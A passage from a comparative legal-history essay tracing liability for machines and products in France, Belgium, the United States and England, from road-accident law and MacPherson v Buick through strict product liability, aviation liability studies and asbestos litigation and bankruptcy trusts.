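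Injured drivers still receive lower damages if they were at fault, because Badinter had to keep premiums from rising. Insurers soon sold drivers separate cover. Tunc paid 250 francs for it in 1985, about the price of a tank of petrol.

The table shows how the same accident is treated after each of these changes. A careful driver in a car with no defects hits a pedestrian who stepped out without looking. The injury is valued at 100, the pedestrian's mistake was foreseeable, and a court that divides the blame assigns half to the pedestrian.

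| Rule | Pedestrian receives |
|---|---|
| Fault liability under article 1382 | 0 |
| Presumption of fault, from *Teffaine* (1896) | 0, if the driver proves care |
| Presumption of liability, from *Jand'heur* (1930) | 50 |
| *Desmares* (1982) | 100 |
| Law of 5 July 1985 | 100 |

Some judges tried to preserve the old law by calling ordinary carelessness inexcusable. On 20 July 1987 the Cour de cassation decided eleven such cases and quashed ten of the judgments. It defined inexcusable fault as a deliberate act of exceptional gravity that exposes a person, for no good reason, to a danger they should have recognised. The one pedestrian who lost had climbed an embankment and a wall in the middle of a four-lane road at night, then jumped down in front of a car, although there was a protected crossing 75 metres away.

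The statute reduced litigation. Tunc cites an insurance industry expert who said that the share of claims for death or permanent disability that went to court fell from 28 to 12 per cent within six years. But the statute also created new questions of definition, such as who is a driver. Someone who pushes a car along the road with one hand on the steering wheel is not a driver, and so receives better protection than a driver would.

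The first article of the new statute applies its rules to accidents in which a motor vehicle is "involved". Chabas (1997), in *Dix ans d'application de la loi du 5 juillet 1985*, argues that Parliament meant this only to define the scope of the law, and expected victims to go on using the code to establish who was liable. From 1987 the Cour de cassation held instead that the law was self-contained, and involvement became the test of liability. If Chabas is right, the court had turned an introductory provision into a rule, as it had earlier done with the code. Tunc, however, thinks that the drafters did want to replace causation with a looser link.

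### The same words in Belgium

Belgium had an identically worded article and the same kinds of industrial accidents. Its Cour de cassation changed its interpretation of article 1384 in May 1904, eight years after *Teffaine*, but read it differently from the French court. The state's advocate there, Edmond Janssens, argued that the word "act" must have the same meaning for things as for persons. An employer answers for an employee's wrongful acts, he reasoned, so a custodian should answer for something wrong with the thing, which can only be a defect. The court agreed. A Belgian victim therefore has to prove that the thing was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

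This requirement excludes most road accidents. The pedestrian in the table, hit by a careful driver in a sound car, would have received nothing from a Belgian court in 1958, when Piret compared the two countries. But the Belgian rule could help where a machine had failed. In a 1956 case, a passer-by was injured when a badly fitted axle broke on a bus. The claimant in a similar English case, involving a lorry, had lost in 1923. In Belgium it apparently doesn't matter whether the custodian could have discovered the defect.

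Belgian judges also relaxed the requirement over time. They allowed a court to infer a defect if the accident could not have happened without one. In 1920 they treated a live electric cable lying on the ground as defective because of where it was. In 1954 they accepted that a hill could be defective after digging had cut into its slope.

Luxembourg, which also had the same text, followed the French courts closely. In the 1950s, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg tried to agree on common rules for road accidents. They drafted rules on compulsory insurance but could not agree on when a motorist should be liable. Luxembourg argued for the French solution without success.

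The wording of the sentence did not decide the outcome. French judges drew from it strict liability for almost all things, Belgian judges drew liability for defects, and for most of the nineteenth century neither drew anything from it. But the sentence gave a court that wanted to change the law a text to rely on, which German judges lacked in the Echterdingen case.

Piret, a professor and a judge of the Belgian Cour de cassation, preferred the narrower and more orderly Belgian rule. He complained that most French "acts of things" came from a human mistake that the victim could have proved. That criticism is fair for a case about a golf club but weaker for engines and lorries, because in the accidents that led to *Teffaine* and *Jand'heur*, the victims' side could not prove a mistake or had not yet done so.

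### Who paid, and who took care

Neither Piret nor Tunc offers evidence that article 1384 made machines safer. The article makes the custodian liable, usually the user or the user's employer, and puts pressure on the maker only if the custodian can recover the money from the maker. In *Teffaine*, the appeal court ordered the engine's manufacturer to reimburse the owners. In road accidents, the driver's insurer usually paid, and the car's maker was not involved unless the car was defective.

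Tunc went too far in believing that insurance had removed any effect of liability on how people drove. Tunc's own premium was half the normal rate because of a good record, so a careless driver did have something to lose. But such a discount gives a manufacturer no reason to design better brakes.

Meanwhile Parliament, like the German legislature before it, passed separate statutes for particular risks. Vergès lists laws on aircraft in 1924, cable cars in 1941, nuclear energy in the 1960s, oil pollution in 1977 and defective products in 1998, among others. Wagner concludes that French law on liability without fault is now as fragmented as that of any other European country, and that the custodian rule applies mainly where no statute does.

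The fallback is still useful. In a case from 2000, nitric acid spilled onto fertiliser in a warehouse and started a fire. Firefighters moved the melting fertiliser to a neighbouring field, which it polluted. The company that owned the acid and the fertiliser had to pay as their custodian.

The Ministère de la Justice's *Reform Bill on Civil Liability* (2017) proposed rewriting this whole area of the code, but Knetsch (2022) observed that the government seemed to have postponed the reform.

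## The United States: from defective cars to liability for all products

Unlike French courts, which held a machine's custodian liable, American courts made its maker directly liable to the victim. To do so, they had to overcome privity, the old rule that only a buyer who had a contract with the maker or supplier could sue them over a defective product.

### The mail coach and the mislabelled poison

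The rule came from an English case, *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842). A mail coach collapsed and injured its driver, who sued the coach's supplier. The supplier's contract was with the Postmaster General, not the driver, so the Court of Exchequer held that the driver had no claim. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, predicted "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if outsiders could sue over other people's contracts.

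*Exploring the Fault Lines* (Ranney, 2022) explains that privity caused little trouble while people bought their tools and furniture from the craftsmen who made them. After the American Civil War, manufacturers increasingly sold through wholesalers and shops. This meant that the only person who could sue the manufacturer was a merchant, who was unlikely to be using the product when it failed.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, made an exception in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852). A manufacturer had put a dandelion label on a jar of belladonna, a poison, and sold it to a druggist. The woman who eventually took it nearly died. The court held the manufacturer liable to her because its negligence had put human life in "imminent danger".

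Judges then had to decide which other things were imminently dangerous. In New York, a steam boiler that exploded did not qualify in 1873, partly because the buyer had tested it, but a painter's scaffold qualified in 1882 and a restaurant's coffee urn in 1909. Minnesota's supreme court stopped drawing this distinction in 1892 and, by Ranney's account, became the first in the country to reject privity outright in a negligence case against a manufacturer.

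Scholars disagree about how many victims the privity rule actually kept from recovering damages. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, argues that, contrary to the usual account, makers of mass-market goods were liable for negligence all along. Lahav found 110 state cases before 1916 that mentioned *Winterbottom*, and only 25 of them concerned products, even counting livestock and buildings.

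| Where the injury happened | Court rejected privity or let the claim proceed | Court applied privity |
|---|---|---|
| Outside work | 7 | 5 |
| At work | 7 | 6 |

When the injury happened outside work, courts rejected privity in every case about a mass-produced article, such as medicine or soap. But workers injured by equipment that another company had made got past privity in only about half of these cases, and they usually couldn't sue their employer successfully either. Reported appeals also leave out people whose lawyers advised them not to pursue a claim.

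### A wheel made of bad wood

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York. He was driving at eight miles an hour when the spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not tested it. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defective wood.

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, looked for the principle behind the exceptions to privity. Buick argued that only things meant to injure or destroy, such as poisons and explosives, were imminently dangerous. But courts had already held the makers of a scaffold and a coffee urn liable, although such things are dangerous only when badly made.

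Cardozo concluded that a manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. The Buick met both conditions because it could go fifty miles an hour, had three seats, and was sold to a dealer who meant to resell it. In Buick's view, the company owed a duty of care only to the dealer, the one person who would almost certainly not use the car. Cardozo wrote that precedents from the age of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day".

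The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. MacPherson still had to prove that Buick was negligent, and the danger had to be probable, not just possible. Cardozo left open whether a victim could sue the maker of a component, such as the wheel company.

Chief Justice Bartlett dissented, pointing out that the wheel company had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels and none had previously proved defective. Reasonable care depends partly on whether the harm that testing prevents justifies its cost. Suppose that one wheel in 80,000 fails and causes $10,000 of harm, the sum at stake in a similar case against Cadillac. Testing is then worth at most 12.5 cents a wheel. The "ordinary and simple tests" that Cardozo required may have cost less than that, but he did not consider whether they did.

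### Fifty years to reach Mississippi

Whether an injured person could recover from a carmaker depended heavily on which court heard the case. A man named Johnson was injured when a rotten wheel on his Cadillac broke, and he sued the company in a federal court in New York. At the time, federal courts developed their own common law for disputes between citizens of different states. In 1915 a federal appeals court ruled that Johnson had no claim without a contract. The next year MacPherson won in New York's highest court on nearly identical facts. The federal court reversed itself in 1919, after a second trial, and Johnson finally won. Kentucky's highest court had already held a carmaker liable to an injured woman in 1911.

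Other states were slow to follow New York. Ranney finds that no other state supreme court relied on *MacPherson* to abolish privity until 1927. Americans had registered 8 million cars by 1920 and 23 million by 1930, so the rule came early by the standards of the English spark cases but too late for many of the first motorists.

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) describes how some courts resisted the ruling. For decades, New York's own intermediate courts continued to ask whether a product was "inherently dangerous". Massachusetts abandoned privity in 1946, in a case about a perfume that burnt a customer's face. Mississippi held out longest of the states Van Detta examines. In 1928 its supreme court overturned a jury's award over the death of a man whose Ford truck had run into a ditch when a defective part broke. The court acknowledged that other states had changed their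 rule but said that Mississippi's was different.

In 1957 a federal appeals court in Boston, hearing a Mississippi worker's claim, predicted that Mississippi would change its product liability rule. Mississippi's highest court acknowledged this prediction in 1962 but decided the case before it on another ground. That same year, the federal appeals court responsible for Mississippi adopted the prediction as the state's law. An injured person there could therefore be better off suing in federal court than in state court until 1966, when the Mississippi court changed the rule.

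These rulings did not help most people injured by cars, because a driver's mistake had caused the accident. Road accidents made up more than half of the tort cases that Ranney counted in five state supreme courts by 1960. Nearly every state refused to classify the car as a dangerous thing whose driver is strictly liable. In 1932 a Columbia University council proposed automatic compensation modeled on workers' compensation, but a New York bill based on the plan failed in 1938 and no other legislature considered it. Ranney's explanation is that car owners, unlike employers, could not pass the cost on to customers.

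### From negligence to strict liability

One of the main arguments for holding manufacturers strictly liable was that they have customers. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was hurt when a bottle of Coca-Cola broke in her hand. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages (Geistfeld, 2003). She sued the bottling company for negligence in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

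In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the plaintiff could not show what the company had done wrong. Chief Justice Gibson upheld her award under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it. But a witness had described the tests on new bottles as almost infallible. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought the court was stretching negligence to reach a result that had little to do with carelessness. He preferred to say openly that a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care.

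Traynor gave two main reasons. First, the manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and prevent others from recurring, which the public cannot do. Second, an injury that would ruin one person is a small cost when the manufacturer insures against it and adds the premium to the price. German judges faced the same problem of proof in the fowl pest case but stopped short of strict liability.

No other judge joined Traynor's opinion, and for sixteen years the main way to recover damages without proving negligence was the law of warranty, under which a sale carries an implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. But warranty belonged to contract law, so privity applied and the seller could disclaim the warranty. In *Henningsen v Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's supreme court removed both obstacles. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after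 delivery, she heard a loud noise under the bonnet, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. The front was so badly smashed that nobody could tell what had failed. Fine print in the contract limited the buyer's rights to the replacement of defective parts. The major American carmakers all used this clause, so a buyer could not avoid it by going to a competitor. The court refused to enforce it, and held that the warranty also protected Helen Henningsen, although she was not a party to the contract.

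Three years later Traynor, now writing for the whole court in California, removed the need for a warranty. CALI's open casebook *Strict Products Liability* reprints the facts. William Greenman's wife gave him a combined saw, drill and lathe for Christmas in 1955. In 1957 he was using the lathe to make a chalice when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. Experts blamed screws that were too weak to hold the machine's parts in place. The manufacturer argued that Greenman had waited too long to give notice under the law of warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, Traynor (1963) answered that notice was irrelevant because the liability did not come from a contract. A manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone.

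The Supreme Court of California applied this rule to cars in *Vandermark v Ford* (1964). Ford argued that the car had passed through other dealers, the last of which had removed the power steering unit before selling it. The court held that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source". If this had been the law in New York in 1916, MacPherson would not have needed to prove that Buick should have tested the wheel.

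### How a private text became law

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors founded in 1923, publishes Restatements. Each one sets out the common law on a subject as numbered rules with comments and examples, and has no legal force until a court adopts it. The first Restatement of Torts included *MacPherson*'s rule in 1934, but Mississippi's courts did not adopt the rule in response.

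The law professor William Prosser led the drafting of the second Restatement of Torts. His draft rule on strict liability covered only food in 1961, but expanded to include products for intimate bodily use in 1962 and all products in 1964. The final version, published in 1965 as section 402A, makes a business liable for physical harm if it sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The business is liable even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

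Very few states had gone that far, so section 402A was closer to a proposal than a restatement. It was also convenient, because a court could adopt a complete rule in a single decision, with commentary on the likely disputes and the support of a respected national body. Mississippi did so in the 1966 case in which it abandoned privity, replacing the law of 1842 with that of 1965. The claimants, whose water heater had exploded, still lost because the installer had left out a safety valve that the manufacturer's instructions required.

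By the late 1970s most states had adopted section 402A or a similar rule, in about a third of the time *MacPherson* had taken. But Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia never adopted strict product liability in tort, although their warranty law sometimes leads to the same outcome. Even in California, the court rejected part of the section's wording in 1972, holding that a victim must prove a defect that caused the injury but need not also show that the product was "unreasonably dangerous".

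Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* objects that this transformation happened mostly without a vote in any legislature. That is true of section 402A in most states, but legislatures could have overruled the courts at any time. Maine's legislature enacted strict product liability in 1973, and many others later kept the principle but limited damages or the time for suing.

The more serious difficulty was in applying the rule to designs. A bottle with a hidden crack is defective because it differs from the other bottles. When the complaint is about the design, every unit is the same, so a court needs another standard for defectiveness. Many courts therefore asked, much as in negligence, whether a safer design was affordable, and the third Restatement, of 1998, made this the general test for designs. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, describes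 the change as a return to fault. Strict liability in its full sense survived mainly for manufacturing errors like the one in MacPherson's wheel.

### Must a car be safe in a crash?

Courts had to address the problem of design when people began to sue carmakers over crashes the car had not caused. In *Evans v General Motors* (1966), another vehicle had struck the side of a Chevrolet station wagon and killed its driver. His widow argued that side rails on the car's frame, which some competitors used, would have protected him better. A federal appeals court in Chicago dismissed the claim. It reasoned that collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose, even though the manufacturer can foresee them, and that only a legislature could require carmakers to build cars in which it was safe to collide.

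Two years later another federal appeals court disagreed, in *Larsen v General Motors* (1968). A head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair back into the driver's head. The judges cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are eventually involved in an accident that injures or kills somebody. They thought it unrealistic to say that a car's purpose is merely to travel when collisions are so common. A manufacturer must therefore take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, a duty now known as crashworthiness. The manufacturer pays only for the additional harm that the poor design caused. If Larsen would have broken a leg even in a well-designed car, General Motors would not owe him damages for that injury.

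*Larsen* prevailed, and in 1977 the court that had decided *Evans* overruled that decision. Until then, whether a carmaker had to consider crashes in its designs depended on where the victim sued. Even under *Larsen*, each jury decided for itself whether a design was reasonable, so a company could win one case and lose another over the same steering column.

Congress had meanwhile done what the judges in *Evans* recommended. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) had accused carmakers of neglecting known dangers, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966, five months after *Evans*. It allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. The first standards took effect in January 1968, two months before the ruling in *Larsen*, and one of them limited how far a steering column could move backwards in a crash.

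Regulation addressed this danger more quickly and uniformly than the courts did, though cars had been on American roads for some seventy years by then. The Act also preserved common-law liability for carmakers that met the federal standards, so the standards became a minimum and juries could still find that a company should have done more. England's railway Acts, by contrast, had shielded careful companies from liability.

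### Whether liability made products safer

Accident figures can't settle this question. According to Ranney, the United States had 1.4 road deaths per thousand registered cars in 1930 and 0.6 in both 1960 and 1970. Most of the improvement came before strict liability, the crashworthiness doctrine or federal standards. Better roads, closed cars and changes in how far people drove also affected the rate.

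Critics think juries often deter the wrong things. Huber, in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, cites vaccines, where lawsuits threatened to drive manufacturers out of business while juries disagreed about which polio vaccine was better. Congress set up a separate compensation scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986. Huber offers examples and arguments but does not measure how often juries make such mistakes. Hyperdimensional calls the whole expansion of liability a failure but concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved.

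The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a more careful argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers stop buying products with bad reputations and regulators can ban them. Most victims also have some insurance. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability for such products adds too little safety or compensation to justify its high legal costs. They found little statistical evidence that it reduces accidents. Their argument is weaker for products that few people buy or that no agency regulates, and they limited their conclusion accordingly.

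The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, that a shortage of good studies does not show that liability has no effect, and that markets and regulators often overlook dangers. They also held that a person whom a manufacturer has wrongfully injured is entitled to call it to account whatever the effect on the accident rate, a claim that statistics cannot settle. The disagreement about safety is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Polinsky and Shavell want evidence of benefits before society pays for the lawsuits, whereas Goldberg and Zipursky would keep victims' right to sue unless liability is shown to fail.

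Small aircraft provide some of the best evidence, because Congress abruptly ended part of their makers' liability. Manufacturers could once be sued over any plane they had built, including planes from the 1930s that were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred claims against them over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. The bar immediately applied to about 65 per cent of the fleet. Lawsuits fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

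In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit as a natural experiment. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane when it turns 18, so if accidents become less likely at that point, beyond what ageing and general trends explain, owners and pilots must have changed their behaviour. According to an earlier version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 from more than 210,000 aircraft registered between 1982 and 2003. Half of the sample had been in an accident, compared with 13 per cent of the whole fleet, so they reweighted it to match the fleet.

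Ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 per cent, as Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Part of the reduction came from owners flying the exempted planes less. They also flew them less often at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

The result does not show that product liability makes products more dangerous. The study holds the manufacturer's precautions constant, so it cannot detect any safety features that manufacturers had added eighteen years earlier for fear of lawsuits. Pilots also have far more control over accidents than most consumers do. Even if Gladys Escola had expected no damages, she could hardly have handled her bottle more safely.

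Liability also affected which planes people flew. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales of new aircraft to this rise, and the fall left pilots flying older planes. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose home-built planes, which crash more often. Strict liability can usefully discourage dangerous products, but in this case it reduced sales of new planes while older ones stayed in use.

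Liability probably did not cause the whole fall in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a recession and high interest rates. But Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, resumed production soon after the 1994 Act.

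## Asbestos: slow disease, mass claims and bankrupt defendants

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that industry used to insulate ships, boilers and buildings. Its dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs; mesothelioma, a fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen; and lung cancer, which also has many other causes. Donald MacPherson knew at once that his Buick had injured him and which company had made it, but people who breathed asbestos dust at work usually fell ill decades later, by which time they might have had several employers and handled many companies' products.

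### Forty years of warnings

Clarence Borel began work as an insulator in Texas in 1936. He testified that at the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He and his colleagues suspected the dust was bad for them but thought it dissolved in the lungs. A biopsy in January 1969 showed asbestosis, and in October he sued eleven manufacturers for failing to warn him. Surgeons later found mesothelioma, and he died before the trial.

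Asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared this claim with the medical record in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the first major American ruling against the manufacturers.

| Year | Evidence of the danger |
|---|---|
| 1924 | A doctor in England finds asbestosis in a person who had woven asbestos for twenty years |
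| 1934 | Doctors have begun to report asbestosis among American insulation workers |
| 1938 | The US Public Health Service documents the risk in textile factories and urges precautions |
| 1945 | A study of navy shipyards finds only three cases, but 95 per cent of the workers had under ten years in the trade |
| 1947 | A conference of American hygienists recommends a limit on asbestos dust |
| 1965 | A study finds signs of asbestosis in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers |

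The court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with research and run its own tests. None of the defendants had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. Under this rule, a failure to test counted against the manufacturer, whereas English railways had benefited in court from never testing spark arresters on modern engines.

Borel's widow won under section 402A, the strict product liability rule that Texas had adopted in 1967. In a case about warnings, the rule was close to negligence because a manufacturer only had to warn of dangers it could foresee. The difference still mattered, because the jury found that Borel had been careless of his own safety, which defeated the negligence claim but not the strict liability claim. The jury also found two of the companies strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger but not negligent for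 the same failure, a result the court called "puzzling" but let stand.

The ruling came 39 years after the first American reports of asbestosis in Borel's trade. Part of the delay was due to the disease, which generally appears ten to twenty-five years or more after first exposure. The law added to the delay because workers' compensation prevented most workers from suing their employers, and strict liability for manufacturers was still new.

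### Whose dust was it?

Asbestosis gets worse with each exposure, so the jury in *Borel* could find that every defendant had caused some of the harm, though nobody could tell how much. The court therefore required the companies to show how to divide the damage. When they could not, it held them jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. The jury had set damages at $79,436. Four companies had already settled for $20,902, and any one of the remaining six might have had to pay the other $58,534 if the other five were insolvent.

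Mesothelioma raises a harder problem, because the dust from one job may have caused the disease while the dust from the others played no part. English law normally requires the claimant to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty. If two employers exposed a worker to the same amount of dust, the chance that any one of them caused the disease is no more than 50%, so the claims against both fail under this rule.

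Thomas Fox worked with asbestos insulation in the 1950s, often covered in dust, and later unloaded asbestos at the Liverpool docks. His first employer admitted that it had broken its duty, but his widow at first lost her claim because she could not prove that its dust had caused his mesothelioma. The House of Lords allowed her appeal and two others in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), holding that an employer was liable if its breach had materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that some employers would pay for a disease they had not caused, but thought it worse to leave victims with nothing. Under the old test, an employer could have escaped all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed. Lord Bingham said the danger had been recognised since an official report of 1930 at the latest, 72 years before the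 judgment.

*Fairchild* did not settle how much each employer had to pay, which mattered because many employers no longer existed. One of the workers in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Mr Patterson, had worked for four companies. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22 per cent of the time he was exposed, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, it should pay only for its share of that risk. He compared the shares to raffle tickets, since buying more tickets raises the chance of winning. The table applies each rule to Patterson's case, assuming that his damages were £100,000 and that the two solvent employers were equally responsible.

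| Rule | Family receives | Each solvent employer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | £0 | £0 |
| *Fairchild*, as courts first applied it | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| *Barker* | £16,780 | £8,390 |
| Compensation Act 2006 | £100,000 | £50,000 |

The Law Gazette's *Damages* (2006) reported that insurers' lawyers welcomed *Barker*, while unions and victims' lawyers said the law had deserted victims. The government's notes on the new Act, *Negligence and Breach of Statutory Duty*, explain that *Barker* would also have slowed claims, because victims would have had to bring several to recover all their damages. Parliament restored full liability on 25 July 2006, less than twelve weeks after the judgment. The Act also allowed people to reopen cases they had settled in the meantime.

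Parliament could act this quickly because a suitable bill was already before it and the judges had defined the problem precisely. But the Act covers only mesothelioma. In a 2016 case on asbestos-related lung cancer, the Court of Appeal divided the damages as in *Barker*. The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, has called this area of special rules the "Fairchild enclave" and said that courts were still working out its implications.

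Lord Hoffmann also drew on American cases about DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. About 300 companies had sold it over 24 years, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. A company with a tenth of the market pays a tenth of every victim's loss. It probably supplied about a tenth of the victims' mothers, so over many cases it pays for roughly the harm it did. This works for identical pills, but asbestos products gave off different amounts of dust, so market share is a poor measure of the risk each one created.

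### From one insulator to 730,000 claimants

*Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a study by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, estimates that about 730,000 people had filed claims in the United States by the end of 2002, naming at least 8,400 defendants. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on the claims.

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
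|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other costs | $19 billion | 27% |
| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

Delivering each dollar to a claimant therefore cost about $1.33. This is consistent with Shavell's estimates for ordinary lawsuits, even though lawyers settled many asbestos claims in bulk, which should have been cheaper.

Over 90 per cent of the new claims in the late 1990s and early 2000s were for conditions other than cancer, and many of these claimants could still live normally. They had good reason to sue early, because in many states the time limit began to run once a person had a legally recognised injury, such as scarring around the lungs. Anyone who waited to become ill could lose the right to sue. Some courts solved this with inactive lists, which kept a claim open until the person's health got worse. The lists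 preserved money for the seriously ill, but lawyers disliked them because they delayed fees.

Very few claimants had a trial. RAND counted 526 jury trials between 1993 and 2001, which decided 1,570 claims. Judges sometimes combined hundreds or thousands of claims, let a jury decide the common questions in a few representative cases and applied the jury's answers to the rest. RAND concluded that individualised justice in asbestos litigation was "a myth".

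### Why a global settlement failed

In 1991 a panel of judges transferred all the federal asbestos cases to one judge, Charles Weiner, and many lawyers hoped for a settlement that would resolve them all. About twenty companies negotiated two agreements with leading lawyers for the claimants. The first covered those lawyers' existing clients. The second was a settlement of a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It would have bound people who had not yet sued, including many who were not yet ill.

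The US Supreme Court rejected the class settlement in *Amchem Products v Windsor* (1997). People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, whereas healthy people who had been exposed to asbestos needed a fund that would last for decades, so the same representatives could not bargain fairly for both. Many people also did not know they had inhaled asbestos, so they could hardly decide whether to leave the class.

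*Ortiz v Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a class settlement of about $1.5 billion with one of the companies Borel had sued. Class members could not opt out. Courts can allow such a settlement when a defendant has too little money to pay everyone, but here insurers would have supplied nearly all the money and Fibreboard would have kept almost all its own wealth. The Supreme Court rejected this settlement too and said that the mass of asbestos cases "calls for national legislation".

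These objections were sound, but the courts had no better settlement to offer. Claims surged after the two rulings. Major defendants received 10,000 to 20,000 claims a year in the early 1990s and three to five times as many by 2000, the year Fibreboard entered bankruptcy. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) cited forecasts that asbestos would eventually cost $200 billion to $275 billion.

Congress considered two remedies in 2003 and 2004. One would have allowed only people with cancer or impaired health to sue. The other would have replaced lawsuits with a compensation fund paid for by companies and insurers. Unions and many claimants' lawyers opposed the limit on lawsuits, and the companies could not agree on a formula for the fund. Nobody knew how many claims would come, and the federal government refused to guarantee the fund against a shortfall. Neither proposal passed, and another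 bill for a fund failed in the Senate in 2006.

### Bankruptcy as the last stage

Johns-Manville, until then the lead defendant, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It could still pay its ordinary bills but expected far more asbestos claims than it could afford. The filing stopped all lawsuits against it, and claimants turned to other companies. Manville eventually set up a trust to pay present and future victims. In 2001 the trust cut its payments from 10 to 5 per cent of a claim's agreed value.

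In 1994 Congress wrote this model into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code. A company puts money, shares or insurance rights into a trust, and the court orders all present and future asbestos claimants to seek payment from the trust. The company can then continue operating free of the claims. Three-quarters of current claimants must vote for the plan. RAND suggests that this requirement may have encouraged some law firms to file large numbers of claims, because a firm with more clients had more power in the negotiations.

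By mid-2004, at least 73 companies that had faced substantial numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy, almost half of them since 2000. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Company Name and Year of Bankruptcy Filing (Chronologically)* has 142 entries from 1982 to May 2024, and at least five more companies have filed since then. One of them, Vanderbilt Minerals, denies that its talc contained asbestos but blamed its bankruptcy on more than 1,400 lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Asbestos Lawsuits Prompt Vanderbilt Minerals to File Bankruptcy* (2026).

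The count overstates how many businesses asbestos ruined. It includes General Motors, which had other reasons to file for bankruptcy in 2009, and companies that solvent businesses created to take over their asbestos claims and then file for bankruptcy. Judges dismissed Johnson & Johnson's attempts to do this, including the latest, through Red River Talc, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2025). But an appeals court refused to let claimants pursue CertainTeed, a building materials company, while its spin-off was in bankruptcy (Mealey's, 2026). A company may therefore be able to use bankruptcy to delay claims that it could afford to pay.

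Two bankruptcy filings in the summer of 2026 illustrate what remains for victims. *Uniroyal & Vi-Jon File Chapter 11 Over Asbestos and Talc Claims* (2026) reports that Uniroyal Holding, which inherited a tyre maker's asbestos claims, had received 516,656 claims since 1985. Courts dismissed about half. The company resolved another 216,994 for just under $500 million, or about $2,300 each. Vi-Jon, which made body powder for supermarkets, faced talc litigation that consultants valued at $720 million. The proposed trust would receive $26 million in cash and a promissory note, less than 4 per cent of that figure, plus insurance rights and some other assets.

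An employer has only a weak reason to take care now if it will pay for the harm decades later. Suppose an employer will owe $100,000 to a worker who falls ill in forty years. At 5 per cent interest, that debt is worth about $14,200 today. If the employer has an even chance of no longer existing by then, its expected cost is only $7,100. It would therefore not buy $10,000 ventilation that is certain to prevent the disease, even though the purchase would be worthwhile for society.

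Liability probably still helped to drive asbestos out of American industry once the lawsuits began. Consumption peaked in 1973, the year of *Borel*, but the federal government had begun to limit workers' exposure in 1971, so the decline that followed had more than one cause. Consumption kept falling even after the Fifth Circuit struck down most of a federal ban in 1991. But as claims spread to companies with little connection to asbestos, liability depended more on which companies were still solvent than on how they had behaved. RAND points out that businesses have no reason to change their conduct if they think it hardly affects what they will pay.

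### The same disease in France

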